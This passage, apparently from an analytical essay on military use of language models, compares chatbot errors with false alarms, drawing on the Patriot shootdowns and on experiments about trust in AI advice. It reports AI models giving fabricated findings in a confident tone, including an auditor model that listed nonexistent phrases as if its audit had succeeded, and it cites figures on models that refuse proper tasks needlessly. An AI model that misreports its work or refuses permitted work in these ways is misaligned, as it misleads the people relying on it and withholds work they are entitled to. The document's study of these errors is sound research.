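With so many friendly flights, some false alarms were almost certain. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, and gave the ratio of friendly to enemy as 4,000 to 1. If Patriot had misclassified one flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would have reported 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so fewer than one in five would have been real. At one flight in 10,000, about two-thirds would have been real. The board pointed out that with about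 60 Patriot units watching so many flights, even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown. It judged Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to these conditions, although it would suit a heavy missile attack.

Crews were under pressure to fire because intelligence briefings had warned them to expect missiles with chemical warheads, and a crew that dismissed a real one could have died along with the troops it was protecting. The cost rule favours acting on even a doubtful warning when a needless response does little harm, but here one could kill a friendly pilot, so crews had good reason to check first whenever there was time.

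The Patriot case therefore disproves only the strongest version of the claim, that people who see enough false alarms will stop acting on them. Training, orders, a default that favours action and one unusually convincing alarm can all outweigh weeks of experience. The false tracks may still have reduced trust. A soldier at the controls when Patriot first shot down a real missile told Riggs's team of initially wondering whether it was real.

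### What crews and commanders did afterwards

Distrust was much easier to see after people had died. Riggs's sources said that the day after the loss of the F/A-18, the same battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while it had no contact with headquarters. The battery's officers had the authority to fire but did not trust the system enough to do so. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. This is the closest thing in the Patriot record to a cry-wolf effect, but ignoring the tracks was justified neglect rather than disuse, because 15 ballistic missiles arriving together would have been extraordinary. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles in about three weeks.

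Hawley reports that the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, went further after the second shootdown and denied Patriot units any authority to fire, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. (If the battery facing 15 tracks really had authority to fire the next day, this order must have come later.) Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to obtain approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. It did no harm only because there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. If one had come, the order could have been a clear case of disuse, caused by senior officers responding to two disasters rather than by operators worn down by false alarms. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

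Some units also made it standard practice to keep Patriot launchers on standby after the shootdowns, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army later gave crews a better way to get a second look, a setting called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly before the system fires at a track. This kept Patriot in use without letting it fire unprompted. The Army also accepted that the system is not always right and began teaching trainees how to question its classifications.

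Over-trust nevertheless returned, at least in tests. Hawley wrote in 2007 that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in an operational test of new Patriot software, and in 2017 that such incidents still occurred when tests departed from the script. Rapid turnover may be part of the reason. Hawley writes that people in Patriot units rarely stay in one job long enough to become proficient. A crew member who learned to doubt the screen in 2003 may have moved on within a few years and been replaced by someone who had never seen it fail, so the unit could lose that caution even if the individual kept it.

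Hawley also mentions the opposite danger, that operators who trust the automation too little could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. That would be disuse in the full sense, but Hawley gives no case in which it happened.

### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators know the outcome, which can make a mistake look more obvious than it was at the time. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence after the launch to call off the engagement. Hawley called this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

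Hawley's own account has a similar weakness, because he had a reason to see the shootdowns as proof of what he had been saying for a decade. In 1992 he had written a paper warning of trouble if the Army kept using the automatic mode. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened", which counts in favour of his expertise. The full reports of the Army boards and the Defense Science Board are classified, so outsiders depend heavily on his quotations from them.

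The same facts also support other explanations. *Machine Failing*, a study of military software accidents that includes the Patriot shootdowns, traces such accidents to the way armed forces buy software, in which contractors settle the design early and soldiers can comment only when it is too late to change much. On this view, asking whether operators trusted the system too much or too little misses earlier causes. Both explanations could be true, since Hawley also blames early design decisions and the Army's rigid development process.

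Investigators also look into accidents because of how they ended. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook a Navy jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down. A Navy investigation followed, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes. There is normally no inquiry when a crew correctly ignores a phantom missile. The battery that held its fire against the second F/A-18 and the one that ignored 15 tracks are known only because unnamed soldiers talked to a reporter.

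A collection of such reports therefore can't show how often ignoring an alarm is a mistake. For Guam, that would require knowing how many low-altitude alerts there were before the FAA restricted the system, how many were genuine, and how controllers responded. For Patriot, it would require a count of every false track and a record of what each crew did about it. Without these figures, readers can find examples of misuse in the shootdowns and of disuse on Guam, but can't tell which is more common.

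## How a language model's answer differs from an alarm

The cry-wolf argument assumes that people learn from a chatbot's errors much as they learn from false alarms. Some differences between chatbots and alarms make disuse less likely than the alarm research suggests, while others make it more likely.

### Requested answers and unrequested alerts

People who suffer from alarm fatigue usually can't control how many alarms they hear, whereas an officer can ask a chatbot fewer questions if the answers become tiresome. This considerably weakens the comparison with alarm fatigue, but it matters less for the cry-wolf effect, because a few bad answers are enough to cause it.

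The comparison with alarm fatigue is stronger when software sends alerts that nobody requested. A staff system might use a language model to send a warning whenever two intelligence reports conflict. Researchers are also developing monitors that flag a model's failures as it writes. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tests some of these with a false-alarm budget of 5%. Such monitors are alarms, and the share of their flags that are false depends partly on how common bad answers are. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, and 2% of answers are bad. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 16 bad ones and 49 good ones, so about three in four flags would be false.

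A requested answer can also contain a false alarm. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) replayed 117 real cases through a weather assistant built on a language model. With a neutral prompt, the model raised some alarm on 87.5% of quiet days, even though it had access to the official alerts. Someone who checked this assistant every morning might soon stop taking its warnings seriously.

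The same assistant also made errors resembling missed alarms. When it couldn't see the official alerts, 38% of its replies during an active alert implied that conditions were calm. Instructing it to disclose that it couldn't see the alerts did not help, as the share was then 45%. A siren that misses a storm is silent, but the assistant gave reassuring answers, which people may find more persuasive than silence.

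People can tire of frequent advice even if all of it is sound. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with help from an AI system whose advice was always correct. When the system advised on every decision, people who rated their own financial skills highly became less willing to accept its advice as the session went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with one's own judgment.

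However, some of this advice resembled nuisance alarms. On four of the eight decisions, the system recommended a different option even to people who had chosen an equally good one. The advice also appeared automatically after each initial choice, so the system was more like one that issues unrequested alerts than a chatbot that waits for a question.

### Errors that the user has to catch

A nurse who responds to a false alarm usually learns that it was false on reaching the bed and finding the patient well. A reader notices a hallucination only if it contradicts something they know or check. Suppose an officer reads 100 summaries, 10 of which contain a hallucination, and notices three of the 10. The model's error rate appears to be 3% when it is really 10%. An officer who judges the model by the errors they have seen will trust it too much, so this difference makes misuse more likely.

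The apparent error rate is the real rate multiplied by the share of errors the user catches, so it depends as much on the user as on the model. An officer who catches eight inventions in ten, using a model that puts inventions in 5% of its summaries, will see an error rate of 4%. That officer can therefore have a lower opinion of the model than a less careful officer has of a worse one.

Even a recent language model can invent claims that are hard to spot. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results and three invented claims about the research, all in the same confident tone. The researcher noticed inconsistencies in the model's account and then checked the source documents. This is a single incident, but a user who knew the project less well might have missed the invented claims.

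A language model's answer is much easier to check when the reader has the source. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model had to find absurd phrases that researchers had planted in documents. When given large batches of documents, it reported phrases that weren't there, such as "telepathic squirrel", in the correct table format and with page numbers. Someone who saw only the table couldn't have told it from a successful audit, but a search of the documents would have shown within seconds that the phrases weren't there.

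Automatic checks can miss errors too. In the weather study, a script that searched for telltale wording caught only four of the 57 false reassurances that people found by hand. Users may also be unsure how many errors they have missed. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 14% of participants didn't know whether hallucinations had ever affected them.

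A caught hallucination may damage trust more than a false alarm does. People can understand why a smoke detector goes off too easily, but an invented reference serves no purpose. An officer who catches three inventions in 100 answers might also suspect that others have slipped through. If the officer knows that they catch only about three in ten inventions, they should conclude that the real rate is about 10%. But few people know how many errors they miss, and they often need feedback to notice bad advice at all.

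### Answers that can be checked and repaired

Someone who hears an alarm can act on it, ignore it or check it. A draft from a language model gives its user more choices, such as keeping the good paragraphs and rewriting the rest. Suppose it takes an officer 60 minutes to write a report unaided, and 25 minutes to prompt a model and check its draft. If the draft is flawed, the officer throws it away and spends another 60 minutes writing the report. When a share p of drafts is flawed, the average time with the model is

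25 + 60p minutes

This is less than 60 minutes as long as p is below 35/60, or about 58%. If checking catches every flaw, the officer should keep using the model even when slightly more than half of its drafts are unusable. This is a version of the cost rule for alarms, with the share of sound drafts in place of the predictive value. L is the 60 minutes of writing that a sound draft saves, and C is the 25 minutes of prompting and checking.

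A draft is more likely to be flawed than any one claim in it, because a report contains many claims. If each of 20 claims has an independent 3% chance of being invented, about 46% of drafts will contain at least one invented claim. But officers can often repair a draft instead of starting again. The table shows how much the result depends on the time needed for checking and repair.

| Prompting and checking | Fixing a flawed draft | Model saves time until |
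|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 60 minutes (full rewrite) | 58% of drafts are flawed |
| 45 minutes | 60 minutes (full rewrite) | 25% of drafts are flawed |
| 55 minutes | 60 minutes (full rewrite) | 8% of drafts are flawed |
| 25 minutes | 15 minutes (repair) | It saves time even if every draft is flawed |

Being able to check and correct answers makes disuse less likely, as it did in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant study. But distrust can make checking take longer. An officer who finds an invented claim may start checking every sentence, which could raise the time for prompting and checking from 25 minutes to 45 or 55. The model might then stop saving time even though its error rate had not changed. An officer who checks that thoroughly would be sensible to give it up, but the checking might be excessive, as it was for many of the students in the study.

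Checking also rarely catches everything. Suppose 10 drafts in 100 contain an invention and the officer catches three of them. The model still saves about 55 hours over the 100 reports, but seven inventions get through. Assuming the officer makes no such errors when writing unaided, the model is worth using only if each uncaught invention does less than about eight hours' worth of harm on average. A wrong date in a training plan would probably do less, but an invented nuclear cargo that sends aircraft to intercept a ship would do far more.

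### An unused model supplies no new evidence

An alarm keeps sounding even when people distrust it, and it may eventually warn of a real danger that nobody can overlook. In the motorway simulator, a single true warning undid much of the effect of a false one. An officer who stops using a chatbot will not see the answers it would have got right, so lasting disuse is more likely with a chatbot than with an alarm.

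Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this problem the "hot stove effect". People tend to repeat what has worked for them, so they find out when they have overrated an option, but not when they have underrated it, because they then avoid it. Denrell and March showed that this kind of learning is biased against new and risky options in particular, and many officers see language models as both new and risky.

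The effect can occur even when people don't give up an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner tries an option whose results vary randomly around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of one. If the first two results average more than zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The learner then averages all the results. Across many learners, the mean of these averages is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative impression of an option whose true value is zero.

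The bias arises because more trials follow a good start than a bad one, and the extra trials dilute it more. A learner whose first two results average +1 will, on average, finish at about +0.17 after ten more trials, while one whose first two average −1 will finish at about −0.67 after one more. Denrell also shows that people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule have no bias on average, but most can still end up underestimating the option, so an officer could come to undervalue a model without reasoning badly.

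This, combined with errors that users fail to notice, could split users into two groups. Suppose again that 10% of summaries contain an invention and officers catch three in ten of these, and that they stop using the model the first time they catch one. After 20 summaries, about 46% will have stopped. The other 54% will have noticed no errors, although they will have missed between one and two inventions each, on average. The same model would then cause both disuse and misuse in one headquarters. Few people would quit after one error, but a less extreme rule would produce the same split more slowly.

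Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when people adapt more slowly or remember past results less reliably, but both also make people persist longer with options that really are poor. Commanders who ordered their staffs to keep trying a model would face the same trade-off. The order would help if the early failures were bad luck but waste time if the model was unsuitable.

Alarms can also stop supplying evidence if people no longer investigate them or if someone switches them off, as the FAA largely did on Guam. Officers can learn about a model from colleagues who still use it, but this may not remove the bias. Denrell notes a similar problem with online reviews. People avoid products with poor reviews, so fewer buyers are left to correct a review that was too harsh. A model's bad reputation within a unit could persist for the same reason.

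### Many tasks and frequent new versions

A smoke detector does the same job for years, whereas a language model may write letters, summarise cables and suggest courses of action, and its developer may replace it within months. An officer who gave up on a chatbot in early 2025 may be distrusting a model the service no longer offers. If the replacement is more reliable, distrust that was justified at the time can turn into disuse even though the officer's opinion hasn't changed.

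Trust can also go out of date, because a new version may be better in one respect and worse in another. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether models acting as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, could tell the tasks they should do from those they should decline. Sensitivity (d′), which measures this ability, rose from 1.37 in GPT-5.4 to 1.78 in GPT-5.5, but the newer model was also readier to act. Together, these changes imply that needless refusals fell from about 21% of proper tasks to 9%, while correct refusals fell from about 71% of improper tasks to 66%. A user who disliked GPT-5.4 because it refused too much therefore has a reason to try GPT-5.5, but one who disliked it for going ahead when it should have stopped does not.

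A model's size and name are poor guides to this kind of behaviour. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether particular actions were warranted, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. One release of Mistral-Small-24B was too reluctant to endorse an action, while another release of the same size was too willing.

A language model's range of tasks can also help to correct old distrust, if the officer judges each task separately, which Lee and See call functional specificity. An officer who distrusts only a model's movement tables will still open it for other work, and may notice when the tables improve. CSET warns, however, that systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse.

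Officers would do better to doubt particular kinds of answer than to doubt the whole model. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites evidence that hallucinations cluster at the boundaries of a model's knowledge, which gives users a reason to doubt specific content in advance. A rule such as "check anything about obscure units" might remain useful after the model changes, although the boundaries will move.

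### Plans and forecasts with no answer to check

A fire alarm is either true or false, but it may never be clear whether a recommended plan was right. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary published by the US Army War College in August, points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, while a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. Identifying an enemy vehicle is a puzzle, and predicting the enemy commander's intentions is a mystery.

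The cry-wolf effect depends on people learning that earlier warnings were false. If nobody can establish whether a plan was bad, officers have little reason to revise their opinion of the model that suggested it. Those who trusted the model at first and those who doubted it may both keep their original view, so this difference tends not to favour either misuse or disuse.

Career incentives may push commanders towards misuse. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that commanders who follow their own judgment and turn out to be wrong may look negligent, whereas those who followed an AI system can say they used the most advanced tool available. This would matter most where nobody can show that the recommendation was bad. Hay is reasoning from incentives, though, and wants the Army to test how soldiers behave with AI under combat-like conditions.

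Staff can usually check parts of a plan, such as distances, fuel consumption and the number of vehicles available, even if they can't check the whole. The plan Donovan proposed in the July 2025 war game ignored resource limits, and the team eventually noticed. Such errors could start a cry-wolf effect, but they would be an imperfect guide to the plan's quality. An officer might reject a good idea because of one wrong distance, or accept a bad one because all the distances were right.

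Pfaff also reports an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching a system that rarely fails. They argue that a system that fails more often is typically safer because it keeps people's attention. If this is right, some loss of trust after hallucinations would be useful.

The argument works only if users become attentive enough to make up for the extra errors. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch nine errors in ten, one error gets through per 100 outputs. With a system that is wrong 2% of the time, 1.6 errors get through if users have relaxed and catch only two in ten, so the less reliable system is safer. But if users of the less reliable system catch eight errors in ten instead of nine, two errors get through and it is no longer safer. The calculation also leaves out the time users spend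 checking.

Wickens and Dixon's meta-analysis counts against Zerilli and colleagues' argument as a general rule, because person and machine together performed steadily better as the machine became more reliable. The studies it covered tested detection aids, mostly in short experiments, so they are weaker evidence about vigilance over months. The argument also depends on people paying more attention to an unreliable system because they see it fail. If nobody can identify a planning model's failures, the model may be unreliable without keeping anyone alert.

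### The threshold for answering

A language model's decision whether to answer is its closest formal parallel to an alarm. An alarm sounds only above its threshold, and a model can likewise decline to answer unless its chance of being right is high enough. An invented answer then corresponds to a false alarm, and declining a question the model would have got right corresponds to a miss.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers have in effect been pushing this threshold towards zero. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can't lower the score and may raise it, so a developer who optimises for these tests will favour a model that guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers only as right or wrong.

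They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and scoring the answers as follows:

- a correct answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points

If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is three points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points.

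As with an alarm, how sure a language model should be before it answers depends on the consequences of a mistake. An officer looking for ideas might want an answer that has a 30% chance of being useful, while an officer checking the location of a hospital before a strike would want the model to abstain unless it was nearly certain. One fixed threshold can't suit both officers, just as a single alarm couldn't suit all of Bolton and Katok's players.

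A later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the scoring rule on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% each gave so many wrong answers that it would have scored higher by always abstaining.

A simple remedy worked better, which was to have the model answer each question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. An ordinary accuracy test would count this as a decline, but most officers would probably prefer the version that abstains.

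Smaller models may hardly respond to a stated confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, telling them to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. An officer who told such a model to answer only when 90% sure might get many more refusals and wrongly conclude that it was comparing its confidence with the threshold.

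A model can also abstain more often without getting better at judging when to abstain. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, just as raising an alarm's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Dong and colleagues could shift a model's threshold for endorsing an action without significantly changing its sensitivity. This improved accuracy in models that had been too cautious and reduced it in models that had been too ready to act.

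### How users respond when a model abstains

Abstaining, or declining to answer, could make a model look worse while making it safer. An officer who catches three of the ten inventions in 100 summaries sees three failures. If the model abstained on those ten summaries instead, the officer would see ten. Whether the officer then used the model less would depend on whether they minded a refusal as much as an invention.

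Wolczynski and colleagues tested how abstention affects users. In half of the design, the system advised on every decision. In the other half, participants learned that the system would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of the early decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often participants switched to the option the system recommended.

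| Participants | System had always advised | System had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own expertise highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The system abstained at random, so the higher acceptance among self-rated experts was not a response to better advice. These participants also reported less mental effort when the system sometimes abstained, which fits Wolczynski and colleagues' explanation that constant advice is tiring. Acceptance fell among other participants, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

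Higher acceptance wasn't always an improvement, since some participants switched between two equally good options. The self-rated experts were only 115 members of the public who made imaginary financial decisions for about 15 minutes. If the result applies to military staffs, abstention would do most to prevent disuse among officers who are confident in their own judgment, such as experienced intelligence analysts. A junior officer in an unfamiliar job might find refusals unhelpful, and would still have to produce the answer without the model.

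## Experiments on AI advice that turns out to be wrong

Psychologists were studying how people respond to bad advice from machines well before chatbots existed, and their best-known result is that people stop using a useful machine after seeing it err. Experiments with language models support this less strongly. People follow a model less once they learn it was wrong, but without that feedback they may keep following one that has been wrong every time.

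### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when the algorithm does better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies of this tendency, with 2,367 participants in all.

In one study, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They used real applications to forecast how past students had ranked against their classmates, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same data. One group first saw how accurate 15 of the model's forecasts had been, a second saw the accuracy of 15 of their own, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for the next ten students would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

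People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Choosing their own forecasts instead was disuse, because the model's were more accurate and would have earned them more money. The model missed a student's true rank by about 23 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for participants. Its forecasts would have earned them an average of $1.78, and their own would have earned $1.38.

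Seeing the model's results also made people less likely to choose it when its advantage was much larger. In two other studies, people forecast how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

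Seeing the model err lowered participants' confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person err lowered confidence in the person's forecasts in only one. High expectations of the model may have contributed to this difference. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was closer but still too high.

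Among people who thought the model was likelier than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. The model's errors were a good reason to think less of it, but choosing a worse forecaster was a mistake. The effect can be modest, since most people in this subgroup still chose the model.

Participants in these studies had to take all of the model's forecasts or none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An officer can rewrite as much of a chatbot's draft as necessary, so the original studies may overstate how readily officers would stop using one.

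### Trust after confident errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tracked users' trust from one question to the next. Participants saw 60 questions with invented premises, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI system. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgment, and then learned whether the answer was correct. The system was normally right 70% of the time, and every answer with confidence above 55% was correct.

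After the tenth question, the system gave some participants five wrong answers in a row, each with at least 70% confidence. It then went back to normal for the remaining 45 questions. These participants bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw the confident errors. They also became worse at judging when the system was right, and earned about 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2.

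In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet soon afterwards | Average bet after question 40 | Total earned after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 147 cents |
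| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 118 cents |

The drop after a single error was small enough to be due to chance. Bets stopped falling after about five errors but hardly recovered. The drivers in the motorway simulator recovered much faster.

Some lasting caution was reasonable. By the end of the main experiment, a participant who had been shown the five confident errors would have seen about 19 answers with a confidence above 70%, about a quarter of them wrong. Nobody told participants that the system had returned to normal. They also could not stop using it, and they were betting on their own judgment, so someone sure that an answer was wrong could bet heavily that it was wrong. A low bet therefore shows doubt about how to read the system's confidence rather than disuse.

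### Language models that argue for a wrong answer

The advice in these older experiments was a number or a short answer. A language model can also give reasons and respond to objections, which might keep people following it even when its record is poor. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments, using GPT-4.5 in the first three and GPT-5 in the last.

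Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser in an online chat. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants then switched to its answer.

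| Fifth question | Participants learned the right answers | Model had always been right | Model had been right half the time | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant was right and sure of it (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Participant was right and sure of it (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
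| Participant was sure, rightly or wrongly (Experiment 4) | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently wrong model much less than a consistently right one. Without that feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. In Experiment 3, they even followed the consistently wrong model slightly more (48% to 38%), though that gap could be due to chance.

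On the fifth question of Experiment 3, the model always produced an argument for a wrong answer, and participants' initial answers were correct, with 95% confidence on average. Of those who had seen the model be right four times, 67% abandoned their correct answer because of that argument, so the figure measures misplaced trust. Those who had seen it fail four times were better off distrusting it, so their cry-wolf effect improved their calibration and was not disuse.

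Even clear evidence of failure did not always stop people from following the model. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants switched to its answer after learning that it had been wrong four times out of four. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because participants were so unsure of their own answers. Participants in this group rated the model's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. The cry-wolf argument depends on people using a system less when they trust it less, and that link was weak in this experiment.

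Suspecting an error also had less effect than having it confirmed. In Experiment 2, participants got no feedback but often resisted false claims on the first four questions. When they disagreed with the model, conversations with the consistently right model changed their minds 83% of the time, compared with 53% for the consistently wrong one. They also thought the wrong model had made more mistakes, but they followed both models equally on the fifth question.

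An officer can confirm an error by looking up a reference and finding that it doesn't exist. An officer who finds a paragraph odd but doesn't confirm an error may go on using the model as before. Readers miss many fabrications, so confirmed errors may be a small share of the total.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In Experiment 4, 83% of participants who disagreed with the model on the first question switched to its answer, before it had any track record. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which was not significantly higher. In Experiment 3, however, the consistently correct model persuaded 67% of people who received feedback and only 38% of those who did not. Learning that the model has been right may therefore still raise trust when people are sure of their own view.

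### Comparison with human advisers

In Experiment 4, some participants had GPT-5 as their adviser and others had another participant, but they weren't told which. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

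People therefore reacted more strongly to the model's record than to a person's, which fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people judge a machine's errors more harshly. But they trusted the model more to begin with, and a model that had been wrong half the time was still about as persuasive as a person who had never been wrong. Judging machines more harshly doesn't necessarily make people prefer human advice.

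The human advisers were not strong competition for the model. They had to argue for an assigned answer, which contradicted their own initial answer on 48% of questions, and their typical message was about a quarter as long as the model's. An experienced intelligence analyst would be more persuasive on a familiar subject.

Jones and colleagues also found that participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were better at resisting the model, but those who said they knew more about a subject were not. In Wolczynski and colleagues' financial experiment, by contrast, people who rated their own expertise highly accepted less advice. The systems differed, though, since one argued its case in conversation and the other only recommended an option.

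Participants were not paid for accuracy, and the models they talked to are now more than a year old. Participants also had to exchange at least two messages with the adviser, so they couldn't decline to consult it. The experiments show how far people follow a model's advice once they have asked for it, but not whether they would stop asking.

### What people pay for an unreliable tool

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, ran an experiment in which people could refuse to use an AI tool. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed one, three or five times. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a series of new diagrams, and earned 50 cents for each one it drew correctly.

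For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Participants who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, and the others kept the money. Under this rule, a participant's best bid is what they think one use is worth, and a bid of zero means not using the tool. If the tool works 90% of the time, one use is worth 45 cents on average.

| Failures in ten attempts | Average value of one use | Mean bid | Bid as a share of value |
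|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents | 60% |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents | 69% |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents | 84% |

People who had seen more failures bid less, as the cry-wolf argument predicts. But the tool's value fell by 20 cents between the top and bottom rows, while bids fell by only 6. Bids were furthest below the tool's value when it had failed just once. Someone who bids 27 cents for a use worth 45 cents turns the tool down at every price in between, which is disuse. The failures can't be the main cause of this disuse, because it was greatest among the people who had seen the fewest failures.

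Risk aversion could also explain the low bids. Some people would take a sure payment of less than 45 cents over a gamble worth 45 cents on average. But risk aversion should lower bids most for the tool that failed half the time, because its results were the least predictable, and bids for that tool were the closest to its value.

Participants also had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their skill. If they had expected their prompts to work only 60% as often as those in the demonstration, they would have bid 27, 21 and 15 cents, a steeper fall than in the actual bids. Neither explanation accounts for the pattern by itself. People may have held firm views about AI that ten examples could not change much, or they may have bid closer to the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

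Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because a tool that fails at easy tasks seems less predictable. Mean bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People who rarely or never read about AI may be an exception. After five failures, they bid less if the failures had been on easy diagrams. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that mistakes on easy tasks might especially put off soldiers who are new to the technology.

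Participants in this experiment also faced a simpler choice than officers do. They kept their money if they didn't use the tool, whereas an officer without a chatbot still has to write the report. That should make an officer more willing to tolerate errors, unless a colleague or another program can do the job just as well.

### Recovery of trust

Experiments on repairing trust give mixed results, and several of them don't involve hallucinations. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot's behaviour cut participants' average trust score from about 8 to between 4 and 5. By the end of the experiment, the score had recovered to 7.9 among people who received an explanation from the robot and to 6.2 among those who did not. These scores are ratings, though, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments, people's ratings of a model sometimes differed from what they did with its advice.

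An apology might also help. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three kinds of apology from a chatbot that had made a mistake: a rote one, one that explained the error and one that expressed empathy. Users' preferences depended on the mistake and on their own traits. Every participant received an apology, so the study can't show how trust would have changed without one.

A model may also gain little trust by catching other people's errors. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the mistake. Participants trusted the adviser less after the mistake, but did not trust the AI more for catching it. They dealt with the adviser rather than directly with the AI, so an officer who sees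 a model catch an error in their own draft might react differently.

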